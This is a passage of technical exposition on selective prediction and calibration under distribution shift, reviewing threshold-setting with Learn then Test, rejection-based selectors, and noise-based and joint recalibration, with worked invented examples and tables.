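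With probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, every surviving candidate is within the limit. The user can therefore pick the loosest one, or choose by any other criterion, without weakening the guarantee. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, Learn then Test does not require the error to fall steadily as the threshold gets stricter, so it would still work with the irregular columns in the table above.

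One way to make the correction is Bonferroni, which divides δ by the number of candidates. Another is fixed-sequence testing, which tests the candidates in an order chosen beforehand, usually from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that they could keep considerably more candidates with fixed-sequence testing than with Bonferroni.

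For an example, consider the share of all inputs that a system both accepts and gets wrong. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) controls this quantity by choosing the loosest threshold for which the observed share plus a safety margin stays under the limit. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple p-value for any average loss between 0 and 1:

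$$p=\exp\bigl(-2m(\alpha-\hat Q)^2\bigr).$$

Here m is the number of labelled examples, α is the limit, and Q̂ is the observed average, which must be below α. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 examples, a limit of 10% and δ = 0.10.

| Threshold | Accepted and wrong | p-value | Bonferroni (at most 0.02) | Fixed sequence (at most 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.0% | 0.0007 | pass | pass |
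| 0.7 | 5.0% | 0.007 | pass | pass |
| 0.5 | 6.0% | 0.041 | fail | pass |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 0.29 | fail | fail, stop |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.95 | fail | not tested |

Someone who looked only at the observed shares would choose 0.1. Fixed-sequence testing allows 0.5 and Bonferroni 0.7.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) chose thresholds for a classifier that labels small photographs with 93% accuracy. Combining five rejection scores, 21 candidate thresholds per score and three tuning-sample sizes gave 315 rules, so the Bonferroni correction lowered the allowed chance of failure from 5% to 0.016% per rule. A rule that makes no mistakes needs 59 accepted photographs to pass a 5% error limit if it is tested alone, but 171 if it is one of 315. With 1,000 labelled photographs, the best rule, based on the entropy of the class probabilities, accepted 85% of the test photographs and got only 2.1% of those wrong.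 Its error rate was below the 5% limit because a rule passes only with strong evidence that it meets the limit. With 250 photographs, some scores had no rule that passed. Gogulapati tested only clean photographs and does not extend the guarantee to shifted ones.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies a rule that replaces testing each candidate threshold with choosing the lowest confidence threshold that has an acceptable error rate. It derives a guarantee from the rule's stability, meaning how little the chosen threshold moves when one example is left out.

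### Applying the correction to calibration error

Learn then Test is well suited to requiring that a threshold pass on every perturbation. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when one threshold must meet several limits at once, its p-value is the largest of the separate p-values. This holds even if the tests are dependent, as they are when all the perturbed samples come from the same photographs. Adding perturbations therefore requires no further correction, though each one adds a test the threshold could fail.

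Calibration error suits Learn then Test less well, because the method's ready-made p-values are for losses computed on each example and then averaged, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. A single patient with a stated risk of 30% either falls ill or does not, so calibration error can only be measured over a group. Learn then Test accepts any valid p-value, but someone would have to construct one for calibration error.

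One option is to test each confidence bin separately. Within a bin, the difference between outcome and confidence has an ordinary average, so the formula above can be adapted to test whether this average gap is more than 0.05 away from zero. If every bin passes, so does the calibration error measured over those bins. For a single threshold with δ = 0.10, this takes about 500 accepted examples per bin when the observed gap is zero, and about 3,000 when it is 0.03. With 15 bins and 80% coverage, the 5,000 photographs that Fisch and colleagues used to train a selector would provide only about 270 per bin. Sharper tests need fewer examples, but a chance failure in one bin under one perturbation still rules out a threshold.

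The result would also depend on the choice of bins, and a bin could still pass if opposite errors cancelled within it.

### Has anyone set a threshold this way?

No published system seems to choose the loosest threshold that keeps calibration error within a limit on every simulated perturbation. Fisch and colleagues could apply this rule, since they measure calibration error on labelled, perturbed samples throughout training, but they choose the final threshold by coverage.

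The most similar method is a safeguard that Zhou and Wang tested, which uses error rates instead of calibration error and existing groups of data instead of perturbations. It finds the loosest threshold that a statistical bound certifies for each group, then uses the strictest of these. In simulations with six groups, they set thresholds on three and tested them on the other three. The rule was allowed to exceed the 10% limit on the error rate in 10% of trials.

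| Rule | Trials over the limit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One certified threshold, all six groups in both samples | 0% | 64% |
| One certified threshold, tested on new groups | 27% | 62% |
| Strictest of the certified group thresholds, tested on new groups | 1% | 2% |
| Strictest of the uncertified group thresholds, tested on new groups | 22% | 61% |

The safeguard worked, but the system answered almost nothing. Certification was hard because each group had few labelled examples, and the hardest group's threshold applied to all the others. With a looser limit of 20%, coverage fell from 90% to 28%. The last row shows the risk of using the strictest group threshold without a statistical bound. Compared with a single uncertified threshold, this approach lowers coverage from 83% to 61%, and the error rate still exceeds the limit in more than a fifth of trials.

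The same team's tests on detecting AI-generated images show why a single threshold fails on new groups. They set the threshold on images from four generators and tested it on images from three others. The error rate exceeded the 20% limit in every trial where the new generators were the three hardest to detect, and in no trial where they included at most one of those three. To prevent this, a simulated perturbation would have to be about as hard as the real domain. If it is much harder, the system rejects inputs it could have answered.

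*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) separates training from choosing the threshold, much as Fisch and colleagues do, but sets the threshold by error. Its detector judges whether a language model's written reasoning actually produced its answer. The detector is trained on texts altered in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases and translations. The threshold is then chosen on separate labelled texts to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts within a limit. The detector abstains on 51% of the texts. The guarantee on the error rate holds only for large samples and again assumes that new texts come from the same source as the labelled ones.

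## How well did the method work in its first experiments?

Fisch and colleagues tested the selector on two collections of corrupted photographs and on lung scans from outside the trial that supplied the training data. They report that it cut calibration error by 18 to 25% compared with simpler rejection rules, averaged over a wide range of coverages. The experiments date from 2022 and the photograph classifiers use designs from 2016, so the results apply to image models of that time.

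### The three tests

| | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | One of 10 classes | One of 1,000 classes | Cancer within six years of the scan |
| Base model | WideResNet-40-2 | ResNet-50 | Network for three-dimensional scans |
| Data for training the selector | 5,000 photographs the base model had not seen | Photographs from the base model's own training set | 6,282 scans from a trial in 33 hospitals |
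| Simulated shifts | AugMix | AugMix | Reweighted hospitals |
| Test data | 15 corruptions at five strengths | Many of the same corruptions | 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital |

CIFAR-10-C has 50,000 images for each corruption, because it includes each of the 10,000 standard test photographs at all five strengths. For ImageNet-C, Fisch and colleagues show separate results for 11 corruptions. They had already recalibrated both photograph classifiers on clean images using temperature scaling, so the selector had to improve on recalibrated models.

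The patients from Massachusetts General Hospital met the trial's entry criteria. They were 55 to 74 years old and had smoked at least the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years. But their demographics differed from those of the trial's participants, and their scans, taken from 2008 to 2018, included types that the trial did not use.

Fisch and colleagues compared the selector with five baselines:

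- accepting everything
- accepting the inputs with the highest confidence
- accepting the inputs with the least unusual isolation forest scores
- accepting the inputs with the least unusual one-class SVM scores
- accepting the inputs closest to the training examples

The selector also uses the scores in the last four baselines as inputs, so the comparison tests whether a trained combination does better than the individual scores. Fisch and colleagues left out entropy, the density estimate and the local outlier factor because they did about as well as, or worse than, the other simple scores.

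They trained each selector five times from new random weights and drew five samples from the test data with replacement, so the same scan could appear more than once in a sample. They report the mean and standard deviation over the 25 combinations.

### From bins to one number

To estimate calibration error, Fisch and colleagues sort the accepted predictions by confidence and divide them into bins that each hold the same number of predictions. They use one bin for every 25 accepted predictions, rounded down, up to a maximum of 15. Bins of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9, could be nearly empty.

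They report the root mean square of the gaps (the square root of the average of their squares) and the largest gap. In the ten-input example from the start, the two bins have gaps of 0.14 and 0.06, so the root mean square is 0.108 and the largest gap is 0.14. The plain average is 0.10.

Repeating the calculation at coverages from 5% to 100% gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the range. The main result is a reduction in this area. Here are the curves of two invented selectors.

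| Coverage | No rejection | Selector A | Selector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Average height of the curve** | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Both selectors reduce the area under the error-coverage curve by 25%. At 80% coverage, A reduces the error by 10% and B by 20%. At 20% coverage, A is much better and B doesn't help. All the curves end at the same point, because no inputs are rejected at 100% coverage. A hospital that wants 90% of its scans answered will therefore probably get a smaller reduction in error than the reported 18 to 25%.

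### What the tests found

The trained selector had a smaller area under the curve than every baseline in all three tests, for both the root mean square and the largest gap. At every coverage level, its curve was the lowest or roughly tied with the lowest.

The 18 to 25% refers to the root mean square. Fisch and colleagues present the other results as graphs and don't say which tests or baselines the two ends of the range come from. The range is the same in the first and final versions of the paper, although they added two inputs to the selector and changed the weights in the training loss between versions.

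The gains were clearest on the photographs. Fisch and colleagues suspect this is because AugMix imitates the test corruptions well, and Mintun and colleagues found that some of its operations do resemble them. On CIFAR-10-C, the selector helped most with the corruptions that damaged calibration most, such as Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel at random. This is unsurprising, since a selector cannot remove much calibration error where there is little.

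The one-class SVM baseline did worse than accepting every input, and so did the confidence-threshold baseline on some ImageNet-C corruptions. A confidence threshold can widen the average gap between confidence and accuracy when the model is most overconfident on the inputs that the threshold accepts. For example, suppose half the photographs have a confidence of 0.95 but an accuracy of 75%, and the other half have a confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 45%. The average gap is 0.125, and rejecting the less confident half raises it to 0.20.

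The selector also did better than selecting inputs by their distance from the training examples. Fisch and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned to do more than recognise familiar inputs.

Engineers could also use the perturbations to train the base model itself. Fisch and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10-C, using AugMix images both to train the classifier and to set its temperature. The classifier's calibration error fell, as Hendrycks and colleagues had found, but a selector trained on the same perturbations still reduced the remaining error substantially.

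### Errors that come from chance

The previous section mentioned that perfectly calibrated predictions with confidences near 0.8 show an average gap of about 0.06 by chance when each bin holds 25 of them. On average 20 of the 25 are right, but 18 or 22 is quite common, and either would appear as a gap of 0.08. If p is the true rate and n the number of inputs in the bin, the average absolute gap is approximately

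$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=0.80\times\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{25}}=0.064.$$

An exact calculation gives an average gap of 0.063. The root mean square of the gap is 0.08, and with 15 such bins the largest gap is about 0.16 on average. Using more bins of the same size doesn't reduce the average gap, because the calculation takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging.

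*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes this overestimate and proposes subtracting an estimate of it. The amount to subtract from each bin's squared gap is about p(1 − p)/n. If the bin above had a measured gap of 0.10, the corrected squared gap would be 0.01 − 0.0064 = 0.0036, or a gap of 0.06. The formula Fisch and colleagues give for their own measurements does not include this correction.

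Chance variation matters little for CIFAR-10-C, which has 50,000 images per corruption. At full coverage, a bin holds about 3,300 images, and chance produces a root mean square gap of 0.007 between the observed rate and a true rate of 0.8. At 5% coverage, a bin holds about 167 images and the gap is 0.03.

The lung test is much smaller. The table shows the root mean square gap that chance alone would produce if every patient's stated risk and true risk were both 5%. The last column also accounts for drawing the test samples with replacement, which adds a second round of random variation about as large as the first and so multiplies the gap by about 1.4.

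| Coverage | Scans accepted | Bins | Scans per bin | Gap from chance | With resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67 | 2 | 33 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 134 | 5 | 27 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 267 | 10 | 27 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 669 | 15 | 45 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 1,337 | 15 | 89 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

It is hard to conclude much from the low-coverage end of the lung curve. At 5% coverage, one additional diagnosis changes the observed rate in a bin by three percentage points. The number of bins reaches its maximum of 15 only at 28% coverage, so about a quarter of the coverage range used to compute the area has fewer bins.

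Chance error can also count against the new method. It is largest at low coverage, so it makes any selector look worse compared with accepting everything, and it makes improvements look smaller. Suppose a selector cuts the true gap by a third, from 0.06 to 0.04, and chance adds a gap of 0.04 in both cases. The squared gaps add, so the measured gaps are 0.072 and 0.057, a cut of only 22%.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* warns that chance can also affect two methods differently. A confidence threshold accepts mainly lung patients with very low predicted risks, whose outcomes vary little. In a bin of 45 patients, the gap from chance is 0.015 at a 1% risk and 0.033 at a 5% risk. The trained selector accepted a wider range of risks, so chance added more to its error, but its area was still smaller.

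The standard deviations over the 25 trials do not reveal this bias. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that resampling can show how much an estimate varies, but not whether it is too high on average. The paper measures the bias by simulating data from models whose true calibration error is known. For each sample size, it finds the number of bins that gives the least bias, and this number grows with the sample. Fisch and colleagues' rule also adds bins as the sample grows, but stops adding them at 375 accepted inputs.

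Binning can also hide real errors, which *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes as a loss of fine detail within bins. In the lung test, the bin with the highest predicted risks probably covers a wide range, because few patients have high risks. If half of its patients had a stated risk of 20% and a true risk of 30%, and the other half had a stated risk of 50% and a true risk of 40%, both averages would be 35%. The bin would show no gap, though every stated risk in it was off by ten percentage points. Unlimited data would remove the chance error but not this underestimate of the calibration error.

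### Better calibration but lower accuracy

Fisch and colleagues also plotted the Brier score of the accepted inputs against coverage. With more than two classes, they computed the score from the confidence in the top class and whether that class was right. The trained selector again had the smallest area under the curve in all three tests.

The selector's good Brier score suggests that it did not achieve calibration merely by accepting unpredictable inputs. However, this is weaker evidence than a good result on an unrelated measure would be, because the selector's training loss is closely related to the Brier score.

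On CIFAR-10-C and the lung scans, the trained selector came close to the best accuracy on accepted inputs. On ImageNet-C, it was significantly less accurate than a confidence threshold, although its calibration was much better.

The large number of classes may explain this. With 1,000 classes, a network can give its top class a confidence of only 10%, which is perfectly calibrated if 10% of such predictions are right. The following comparison is invented.

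| Accepted photographs | Accuracy | Average gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with confidence 0.95, right 80% of the time | 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Half with confidence 0.9, right 90% of the time, and half with confidence 0.1, right 10% of the time | 50% | 0 | 0.09 |

The selection in the second row has better calibration and a better Brier score, but half its answers are wrong. Training would favour this selection because the expected squared error is 0.09 for a calibrated confidence of either 0.9 or 0.1. Fisch and colleagues did not test whether this caused the lower accuracy on ImageNet-C. If it did, a user who needs correct labels could add a minimum confidence to the selector's rule, though this would reduce coverage.

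### Which patients did each method reject?

In the lung test, Fisch and colleagues compared the patients rejected at 90% coverage. A confidence threshold rejected a disproportionate share of the patients who later developed cancer. The trained selector rejected relatively fewer of these patients, though its rejections were still somewhat unbalanced.

The imbalance arises because a higher predicted risk usually means less confidence in the answer "no cancer". Suppose 900 patients have a risk of 2% and another 100 have a risk of 20%, and that both figures are accurate. About 18 people in the larger group and 20 in the smaller one will develop cancer. At 90% coverage, the threshold rejects everyone in the smaller group:

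| | Develop cancer | Stay free of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 38 | 962 |
| Rejected by confidence | 20 | 80 |
| Share rejected | 53% | 8% |

The model gives no estimate for more than half of the patients who most need one, even though the estimate of 20% was perfectly reliable. A selector based only on reliability should treat the two groups the same.

How harmful this is depends on what happens after a rejection. If a radiologist examines every rejected scan with special care, high-risk patients might even benefit. But the radiologist then has to estimate their risk without the model's help, and the model provides estimates only for patients who are probably healthy.

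With Fisch and colleagues' selector, more of the patients who developed cancer received a risk estimate, and the estimates for all accepted patients together were better calibrated. Fisch and colleagues infer that the selector is better able to give calibrated predictions for patients with and without cancer, but the evidence doesn't go that far. Calibration can't be checked separately among patients who developed cancer, because the observed frequency of cancer in that group is 100% whatever the stated risk.

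### Rejection can widen gaps between groups

The hospital test compares patients by outcome but gives no results by age, sex or ethnicity. Jones and colleagues found that confidence-based rejection can widen gaps in accuracy between groups.

To find out whether rejection itself was responsible, they built a neutral comparison. It keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real system but chooses which ones to keep at random, regardless of group. Suppose a model is right for 60 of 100 people in one group and 810 of 900 in another, and that after rejection it gives 700 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The comparison keeps 80% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones in each group. Accuracy rises from 60% to 76% in the smaller group and from 90% to 95% in the larger one, so the gap narrows. The real systems did substantially worse than the comparison for the worst-served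 group.

This happened because the models made many confident mistakes in those groups. Jones and colleagues define a prediction's margin as its confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is on a scale where 0 means a 50% probability and 1 means about 88%. A threshold of 1 keeps only predictions with margins above 1 or below −1. The results below are for margins that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

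| Average margin in the group | Accuracy without rejection | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions that includes the normal distribution, a stricter rejection threshold never lowers a group's accuracy if that accuracy is above 50% without rejection, and never raises it if it is below 50%.

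They propose using group labels to train the base model to do well on its worst group instead of on average. The groups then have similar accuracies before any rejection, and a confidence threshold improves accuracy for all of them. This would not help a hospital that cannot retrain the model it has bought, which is the situation Fisch and colleagues assume.

None of these experiments used a selector trained for calibration, and a gap in accuracy differs from a gap in calibration. But overall calibration can also hide errors within a group, so only a breakdown of the hospital results by group could rule out a similar problem.

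### Photographs the base model had already seen

For ImageNet-C, Fisch and colleagues trained the selector on altered versions of the base model's training photographs and set the temperature on clean photographs from the same source. A network is usually more accurate on photographs it was trained on, so a temperature that fits them will be too low for new ones. If the network were right on 90% of the training photographs and 75% of new ones, a temperature that produced an average confidence of 90% on both would leave it overconfident by 15 percentage points on the new ones, even before any corruption.

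This could have affected the comparison in either direction. A badly chosen temperature leaves more calibration error for a selector to remove, so the improvement may be larger than it would be for a properly recalibrated network. But the selector learned from examples on which the base model made unusually few mistakes, which should have made the selector's task harder. The selector also did well on the CIFAR-10-C test, which used photographs kept out of the base model's training, so the reuse is unlikely to explain the whole improvement on ImageNet-C.

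The thresholds in all three tests came from the test inputs without their labels, so the results measure only how well each method ranks inputs, as the previous section explained. Fisch and colleagues' published code also sets thresholds this way unless the user supplies a threshold or separate tuning data.

### Patients without a recorded diagnosis

The lung model predicts whether a patient will develop cancer within six years, but not every patient at Massachusetts General Hospital had six years of follow-up. Fisch and colleagues assumed that anyone without a documented diagnosis between 2008 and 2018 was free of cancer. For a patient scanned in 2016, the records cover at most about two of the six years. They may also omit a diagnosis made at another hospital.

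Missing diagnoses make accurate predictions look too high. If one third of cancers are missing from the records, the observed rate is 2% among patients with an accurate predicted risk of 3%, and 20% among those with an accurate predicted risk of 30%. Missing diagnoses can also hide a real error. With the same third missing, if the true rate were 45% among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, the observed rate would also be 30%.

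The missing diagnoses probably favored the confidence threshold, which accepts mainly low-risk patients, for whom the false gap is smaller. They are therefore unlikely to explain why the trained selector did better. But they make the absolute calibration errors in the lung test hard to interpret, and they could distort the comparison of rejected patients if follow-up was more complete for some kinds of patients than others.

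Analyzing only patients with complete follow-up would help to settle this, but it would leave fewer than 1,337 scans, which would increase the error from chance. Outside researchers also cannot easily do this analysis, because Fisch and colleagues released the data and models for the two photograph tests but could not directly release those for the lung test.

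## Is it better to correct the confidence than to reject the input?

A selector withholds some confidences but doesn't change any of them. An engineer could instead correct the confidences and answer every input. In the artificial example from Fisch and colleagues, the stated probability is 0.2 too low whenever a marker X₂ is 0, which happens for one input in five. At each stated probability, the true rate is therefore 0.04 higher on average. Ordinary recalibration uses only the stated probability, so it adds 0.04 to every confidence. A correction that also used the marker would add 0.2 where X₂ = 0 and nothing elsewhere.

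The table shows the average gap in the original domain and two new ones, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1. The remedies are not adjusted to the new domains.

| Remedy | Original domain | Half the inputs have X₂ = 0 | Probability is 0.2 too high where X₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Add 0.04 everywhere | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Add 0.2 where X₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Reject where X₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

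In the original domain, both corrections remove the whole error at full coverage, while rejection leaves a fifth of the inputs unanswered. But a correction depends on the size and direction of each error, and a new domain can change both. Rejection only requires knowing which confidences are wrong, though in the second domain it leaves half the inputs unanswered.

### Fitting the recalibrator on noisy photographs

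Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, prepare a correction for unknown domains much as Fisch and colleagues prepare a selector. They alter labelled examples and keep the labels, but use the altered examples to fit an ordinary recalibrator. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on a labelled validation set, and list ten evenly spaced accuracies from there down to chance. For a ten-class network that is right 91% of the time, these are 91%, 82%, 73% and so on down to 10%.
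2. For each accuracy, search for the strength of random noise that brings the network down to it.
3. Add noise of that strength to every pixel of every validation image. Each pixel becomes brighter or darker at random, so the image as a whole moves in a random direction.
4. Pool the ten noisy copies of the validation set and fit the recalibrator on them.

No threshold is involved, because the system answers everything.

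Tomani and colleagues applied this to five recalibrators, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from stated confidence to observed frequency. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on rotated, sheared, shifted and zoomed photographs, and ImageNet networks on corruptions such as blur, snow and fog. The table gives the mean calibration error for five of the eleven networks.

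| Network | Untreated | Temperature, clean | Temperature, noisy | Isotonic, clean | Isotonic, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| Xception, ImageNet | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.101 |

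Noise lowered the error in 51 of the 55 combinations of network and recalibrator. The four exceptions are all on ImageNet, and the worst is VGG19. Fitting its temperature on noisy images doubled the error and left the network worse calibrated than it was without recalibration.

These figures may overstate the method's benefit. For each type of distortion, Tomani and colleagues pooled photographs from ten strengths, including undistorted ones, before computing the calibration error. Confidences that are too low on clean photographs can therefore cancel confidences that are too high on distorted ones. The Brier score, which does not allow this cancellation, improved less. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the temperature fit lowered it from 0.603 to 0.565. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, isotonic regression with noise scored 0.643, almost the same as ordinary temperature scaling at 0.644.

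The method also helped on a real shift, ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. On the 113 ObjectNet classes that also occur in ImageNet, noise improved all the recalibrators that Tomani and colleagues tried with ResNet50. This result matters because three of the ImageNet corruptions are themselves kinds of pixel noise.

Replacing the random noise with more realistic alterations (speckle noise, blur, spatter and colour saturation) raised the error of temperature scaling for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 from 0.053 to 0.102. The range of strengths may matter more here than the kind of alteration, since the random noise produces every level of accuracy down to chance.

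### What happens on clean data?

In the ten-class example, the network is right on only about half of the pooled noisy images. A temperature that suits those images is too high for clean photographs, on which the network is right 91% of the time. Tomani and colleagues found the same problem on ImageNet, where fitting the temperature on noisy images left the networks well calibrated under heavy distortion, but about as badly calibrated on clean photographs as they were without any temperature adjustment.

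Isotonic regression largely avoided the problem. It can lower middling confidences a lot while leaving the highest ones, which occur mostly on clean photographs, nearly unchanged, whereas a single temperature changes them all. However, it can also change the predicted class. This hardly affected accuracy on ImageNet, but accuracy fell substantially with a small validation set. Tomani and colleagues therefore recommend isotonic regression when there is plenty of validation data and clean performance matters, and a version that preserves the predicted classes for users who need that.

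Later work found the same conflict on natural shifts. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as a new mammography scanner or a different staining protocol for tissue. For single models, the recalibrators that worked best under shift were fitted on the usual validation images plus about a tenth as many photographs of textures unrelated to the task. On several tasks, however, these recalibrators had a higher calibration error on unshifted data. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift. The textures tended to worsen the calibration of ensembles, for which the team recommends ordinary temperature scaling of each member before averaging.

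### Two groups, two temperatures

A single temperature also fails when one domain contains different kinds of input. Suppose 80% of a two-class network's inputs are ordinary and 20% are outliers. For ordinary inputs, the raw scores of the two classes differ by 2, which gives a confidence of 88%, but the network is right 73% of the time. For outliers, the difference is 4 and the confidence is 98%, but the network is right 62% of the time. Correcting the confidence requires a temperature of 2 for the ordinary inputs and 8 for the outliers.

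| Remedy | Temperature | Coverage | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 0.19 |
| Recalibrate only | 3.2 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Reject the outliers only | 1 | 80% | 0.15 |
| Recalibrate on everything, then reject the outliers | 3.2 | 80% | 0.08 |
| Reject the outliers and recalibrate on the rest | 2 | 80% | 0 |

The temperature of 3.2 best fits the labels of all the inputs together, but with it the network is underconfident by 8 percentage points on the ordinary inputs and overconfident by 16 on the outliers. Rejecting the outliers afterwards does not remove the 8-point error, because the temperature was fitted with the outliers included.

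Zollo and colleagues proved such a result for the two-class model with outliers mentioned earlier. The outliers of each class lie on the wrong side of the boundary, so the classifier gets most of them wrong. Calibration on the ordinary inputs requires 1/T to equal a positive number c. Calibration on the outliers requires 1/T to equal −αc, where α measures how far out they lie, so no single T works for both groups. Selection alone also fails, because it leaves T at 1, which is wrong for both groups unless c = 1. Rejecting the outliers and setting 1/T = c brings the calibration error to zero.

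The theorem assumes tight clusters and plenty of training data for the base model. It also requires the selector to accept a share of inputs at least as large as the share that is ordinary. Zollo and colleagues also show that the two parts must be trained together to reach zero, and the fourth row of the table illustrates why.

The negative half of the theorem covers temperature scaling, and the proof for the closely related Platt scaling is nearly the same, but it does not cover every form of recalibration. In the example, an engineer with enough labels could replace each 88% with 73% and each 98% with 62%, which would give perfect calibration without rejecting anything. Isotonic regression could not do this, because it never reverses the order of two confidences. It would give both groups 71%, which is calibrated on average but no longer separates them. Either repair would fail in a new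 domain where the outliers were harder. If the outliers were only more common, the separate values would still be calibrated, but the shared 71% would not.

### Training the selector and the recalibrator together

Zollo and colleagues call their method selective recalibration. Their most consistent version minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\bigl[c_i\log h_i+(1-c_i)\log(1-h_i)\bigr]+\lambda\Bigl(\beta-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\Bigr)^2.$$

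Here s is the selector's score, h is the confidence after recalibration, and c is 1 if the top class is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term, called S-TLBCE, is the usual loss for fitting a recalibrator, with each example weighted by its score. Before weighting, a recalibrated confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The second term is the squared coverage penalty described earlier.

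The weights connect the selector and the recalibrator. As the selector lowers the scores of the outliers, the outliers have less influence on the temperature, which moves towards the value that suits the accepted inputs. The new temperature then changes which inputs add most to the selector's loss. Sequential training instead fits the recalibrator first and then keeps it fixed.

Like the loss that Fisch and colleagues use, this one is lower when the outcome is more predictable. A calibrated confidence of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69, while one of 0.9 or 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.33.

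Zollo and colleagues tested the method without distribution shift on images of lymph nodes and on ImageNet, using 1,000 and 2,000 labelled examples. Joint training gave a lower calibration error than sequential training at coverages from 75% to 90%. S-TLBCE lowered the error in every case, but S-MMCE sometimes raised it. The team also trained a recalibrator with as many weights as the selector, to check whether the selector helped only by adding adjustable weights. This larger recalibrator's error on ImageNet was 0.26, about ten times that of the other methods.

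### How much does rejection add under shift?

Zollo and colleagues then ran two tests under distribution shift. The first used RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells that each received one of 1,139 genetic treatments. The model has to recognise the treatment, and the shift is a change of experimental batch. The second used CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to classify small photographs. They fitted the selector and recalibrator on clean CIFAR-100 photographs and tested them on the corrupted versions in CIFAR-100-C. During training, they added noise to the inputs of the selector and recalibrator instead of altering the images. They again set the thresholds afterwards, using unlabelled data.

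| Method | RxRx1: error | RxRx1: accuracy | CIFAR-100-C: error | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.308 | 0.274 | 0.071 | 0.438 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.274 | 0.041 | 0.438 |
| + confidence threshold | 0.071 | 0.353 | 0.048 | 0.553 |
| + isolation forest | 0.048 | 0.221 | 0.044 | 0.379 |
| + S-MMCE selector, sequential | 0.036 | 0.218 | 0.030 | 0.503 |
| + S-MMCE selector, joint | 0.036 | 0.218 | 0.043 | 0.489 |
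| + S-TLBCE selector, sequential | 0.036 | 0.219 | 0.030 | 0.507 |
| + S-TLBCE selector, joint | 0.039 | 0.218 | 0.026 | 0.500 |

The first two rows are for full coverage, and the others are averages over coverages from 50% to 100%. On RxRx1, temperature scaling removed 82% of the error without rejecting any images, and the S-MMCE selector removed about a third of the remainder. On CIFAR-100-C, temperature scaling removed 42%, and the best selector removed 37% of the remainder.

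Rejecting inputs by confidence gave the highest accuracy in both tests, but worse calibration than temperature scaling alone. A user who chose a method by its accuracy would therefore get the worst calibration of any method that includes recalibration.

Joint training did less well than the theorem suggested. On CIFAR-100-C, it gave the best result with S-TLBCE, but with S-MMCE it was slightly worse than temperature scaling alone. On RxRx1, sequential training was slightly better than joint training when both used S-TLBCE, and the two tied when both used S-MMCE. Zollo and colleagues suspect that the change of batch altered the best temperature for the accepted images. Such a change can do more harm when the temperature was fitted closely to one part of the old data than when it was fitted to all of it.

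The paper concludes that selection alone is not enough under shift. Its main comparison does not test this directly, because every selector in it works on a recalibrated model. Fisch and colleagues had also applied temperature scaling to their photograph classifiers before training a selector, so the two teams differ less in practice than in whether they emphasize recalibration or selection.

### The price in accuracy

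On RxRx1, the S-MMCE selector lowered average accuracy from 27.4% to 21.8%. If accuracy fell linearly with coverage, it would be about 16% at 50% coverage. The selector tended to reject the images with the highest confidence, which the model most often got right. On CIFAR-100-C, it tended to reject low-confidence images, and accuracy rose from 43.8% to about 50%.

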